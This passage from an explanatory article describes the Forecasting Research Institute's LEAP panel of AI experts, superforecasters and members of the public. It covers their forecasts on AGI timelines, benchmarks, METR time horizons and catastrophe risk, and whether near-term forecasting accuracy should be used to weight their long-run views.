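LEAP covers a wider range of opinion. The panel began in June 2025, and its organizers plan to run it for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues invited experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 119 specialize in AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

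These experts gave dates for human-level AI about twenty years later than AI Digest's respondents did. In the panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happened, the median expected date was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute defined such AI as a system on sale that beats the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. AI Digest's definition was stricter in some ways, requiring AI to be better and cheaper than people at every cognitive task, so a looser definition probably doesn't explain its respondents' earlier dates.

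Many of the panel's questions cover a series of dates, from near to distant. The ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, used the same format for questions about catastrophes, defined as in the 2022 tournament.

| Subject | Median expert's nearer forecast | Median expert's later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Longest software tasks that AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 8 hours by 2030 |
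| Share of US electricity that AI uses | 7% in 2030 | 12% in 2040 |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 15% in 2030 | 30% in 2040 |
| US, UK or EU restricts the first release of an AI system on safety grounds | 25% by 2028 | 75% by 2034 |
| AI causes a catastrophe, if progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% by 2030 | 2% by 2100 |
| AI causes a catastrophe, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% by 2030 | 10% by 2100 |

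Murphy and colleagues say this mix is meant to help policymakers choose between experts who disagree about the distant future. Policymakers could rely on whoever forecasts the near future best, but the researchers first want to know whether short-run accuracy is related to long-run beliefs at all.

The researchers changed several features of the 2022 tournament to get a clearer answer. Panelists must answer all or almost all of the questions, which makes their scores easier to compare. They submit each forecast once, whereas tournament participants could keep updating theirs for months. They also work alone, because the tournament's debates mostly failed to settle disagreements. The researchers acknowledge that the forecasts may still not be fully independent, because all panelists read the same background material and errors in it can push many forecasts in the same direction.

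The panel should eventually be able to detect links that the tournament could have missed. At five or six questions a month, it will include about 200 questions after three years. If half have resolved by then, and the earlier assumption about skill and luck holds, a true correlation of 0.30 between accuracy and long-run views would appear as about 0.21. With the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and eighth surveys, chance alone would usually produce a correlation no larger than 0.12, so the panel would probably detect the link. The main danger is that common shocks could affect many questions at once, leaving only a few dozen independent surprises among a hundred questions.

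### A first test on members of the public

Murphy and colleagues have already compared forecasting accuracy with views about AI, but only among the public. They worried that some members of the public might be answering carelessly, so they looked for people with a forecasting record. They found 832 people who had answered 24 questions in an earlier project, all about events less than six months away. The questions included what the closing price of Meta's shares would be on May 30, 2025, and how warm that month would be in the United States compared with earlier years.

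The researchers split these people into a more accurate and a less accurate half and compared their answers on 68 forecasts about AI. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on 50% of the forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% (about 19 forecasts) and more on 22% (about 15).

At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce only three or four significant differences among 68 independent comparisons, so accurate forecasters probably answer somewhat differently. But they don't clearly favor fast or slow progress. The width of people's ranges could explain part of the pattern. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, many of which asked for 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. If accurate forecasters give narrower ranges, their 25th percentiles will be higher and their 75th percentiles lower, which would count as "more progress" on one forecast and "less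 progress" on another. Comparing only the medians would test this explanation.

The result also gives some reason to doubt that better forecasters think more like AI experts. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts, so if accuracy brought people closer to the experts, the more accurate half should usually have expected more progress than the other half, and it did not.

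None of this settles how to weight a panel of experts. Skill at forecasting share prices and the weather may not carry over to AI, and luck heavily affects a score based on 24 questions. Under the same assumption as before, only about a fifth of the variation in such scores would reflect lasting skill.

### Early results from 2026

The panel's first near-term forecasts about AI were too low. In its fourth survey, from November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

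However, the test had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment on the post. GPT-5.2's score therefore represents five correct solutions, whereas 14% would be about two. The leading models before it had each solved one problem, and not always the same one. The experts were wrong, but only by about three problems, and one such result is a poor basis for ranking people.

A second forecast concerned a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can take a human expert before a model's success rate falls below 80%. When the eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

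The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had doubled in less than three weeks, and it needed to rise only another 10% in almost eight months to reach the experts' median, which will almost certainly prove too low. As with o3, anyone who answered in the survey's last few days could have known about the result, so scores on this question should account for when each expert answered.

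Forecasters with good records can also be surprised in this way. Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025. In mid-January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon, a similar measure with a lower success rate, for the rest of the year. By early March that forecast looked clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026*.

Another of the panel's questions may resolve soon. The fifth survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the benchmark.

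The panel's FrontierMath forecasts can also be checked. The first forecast date was January 1, 2026, and by the end of 2025 Epoch AI had recorded a best result of 40.7%, more than double the 19% the panelists had as a baseline. The institute's reports on the fourth, eighth and ninth surveys give the groups' forecasts but no accuracy scores for individual panelists on any question.

Panelists' long-run views shifted a little between the first and eighth surveys. In both, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. An analyst who eventually weights the panel should use each person's latest long-run forecasts, because some people who got the near term wrong may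 already have changed their minds. Weighting their old answers would penalize them for views they no longer hold.

### Headline forecasts without accuracy weights

Neither project has used accuracy scores to weight its headline forecasts. AI Digest's combined forecast is the median of everyone's median predictions, according to the AI Futures Project. LEAP weights its experts only by raking the panel to match the people it invited, and it weights superforecasters equally within their own group.

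Accuracy weights could still make a substantial difference to LEAP. On questions that asked for ranges, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to individual experts' own uncertainty. If one expert with typical uncertainty got all the weight, only the 49% would remain, and the standard deviation of the combined forecast would fall by about 30%, because √0.49 is 0.7. That expert's central estimate could also be far from the panel's.

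AI Digest could run a simple test sooner. It repeated its survey in January 2026, with questions about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Full results are not due until 2027. If enough people took part both times, the organizers could weight the 2026 forecasts using the 2025 scores and compare the result with the plain median. The weights should differ only slightly between forecasters, because only ten of the 2025 questions produced a usable answer. On the earlier assumption about luck, less than a tenth of the variation in scores over ten questions would reflect lasting skill.

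LEAP's conditional forecasts let policymakers learn from near-term results without ranking the experts. The median expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Once the pace is clear, a policymaker can start from the corresponding figure. The fivefold difference is large enough to affect policy, and the experts stated it before they knew how fast AI would progress, though nobody can check either percentage in time.
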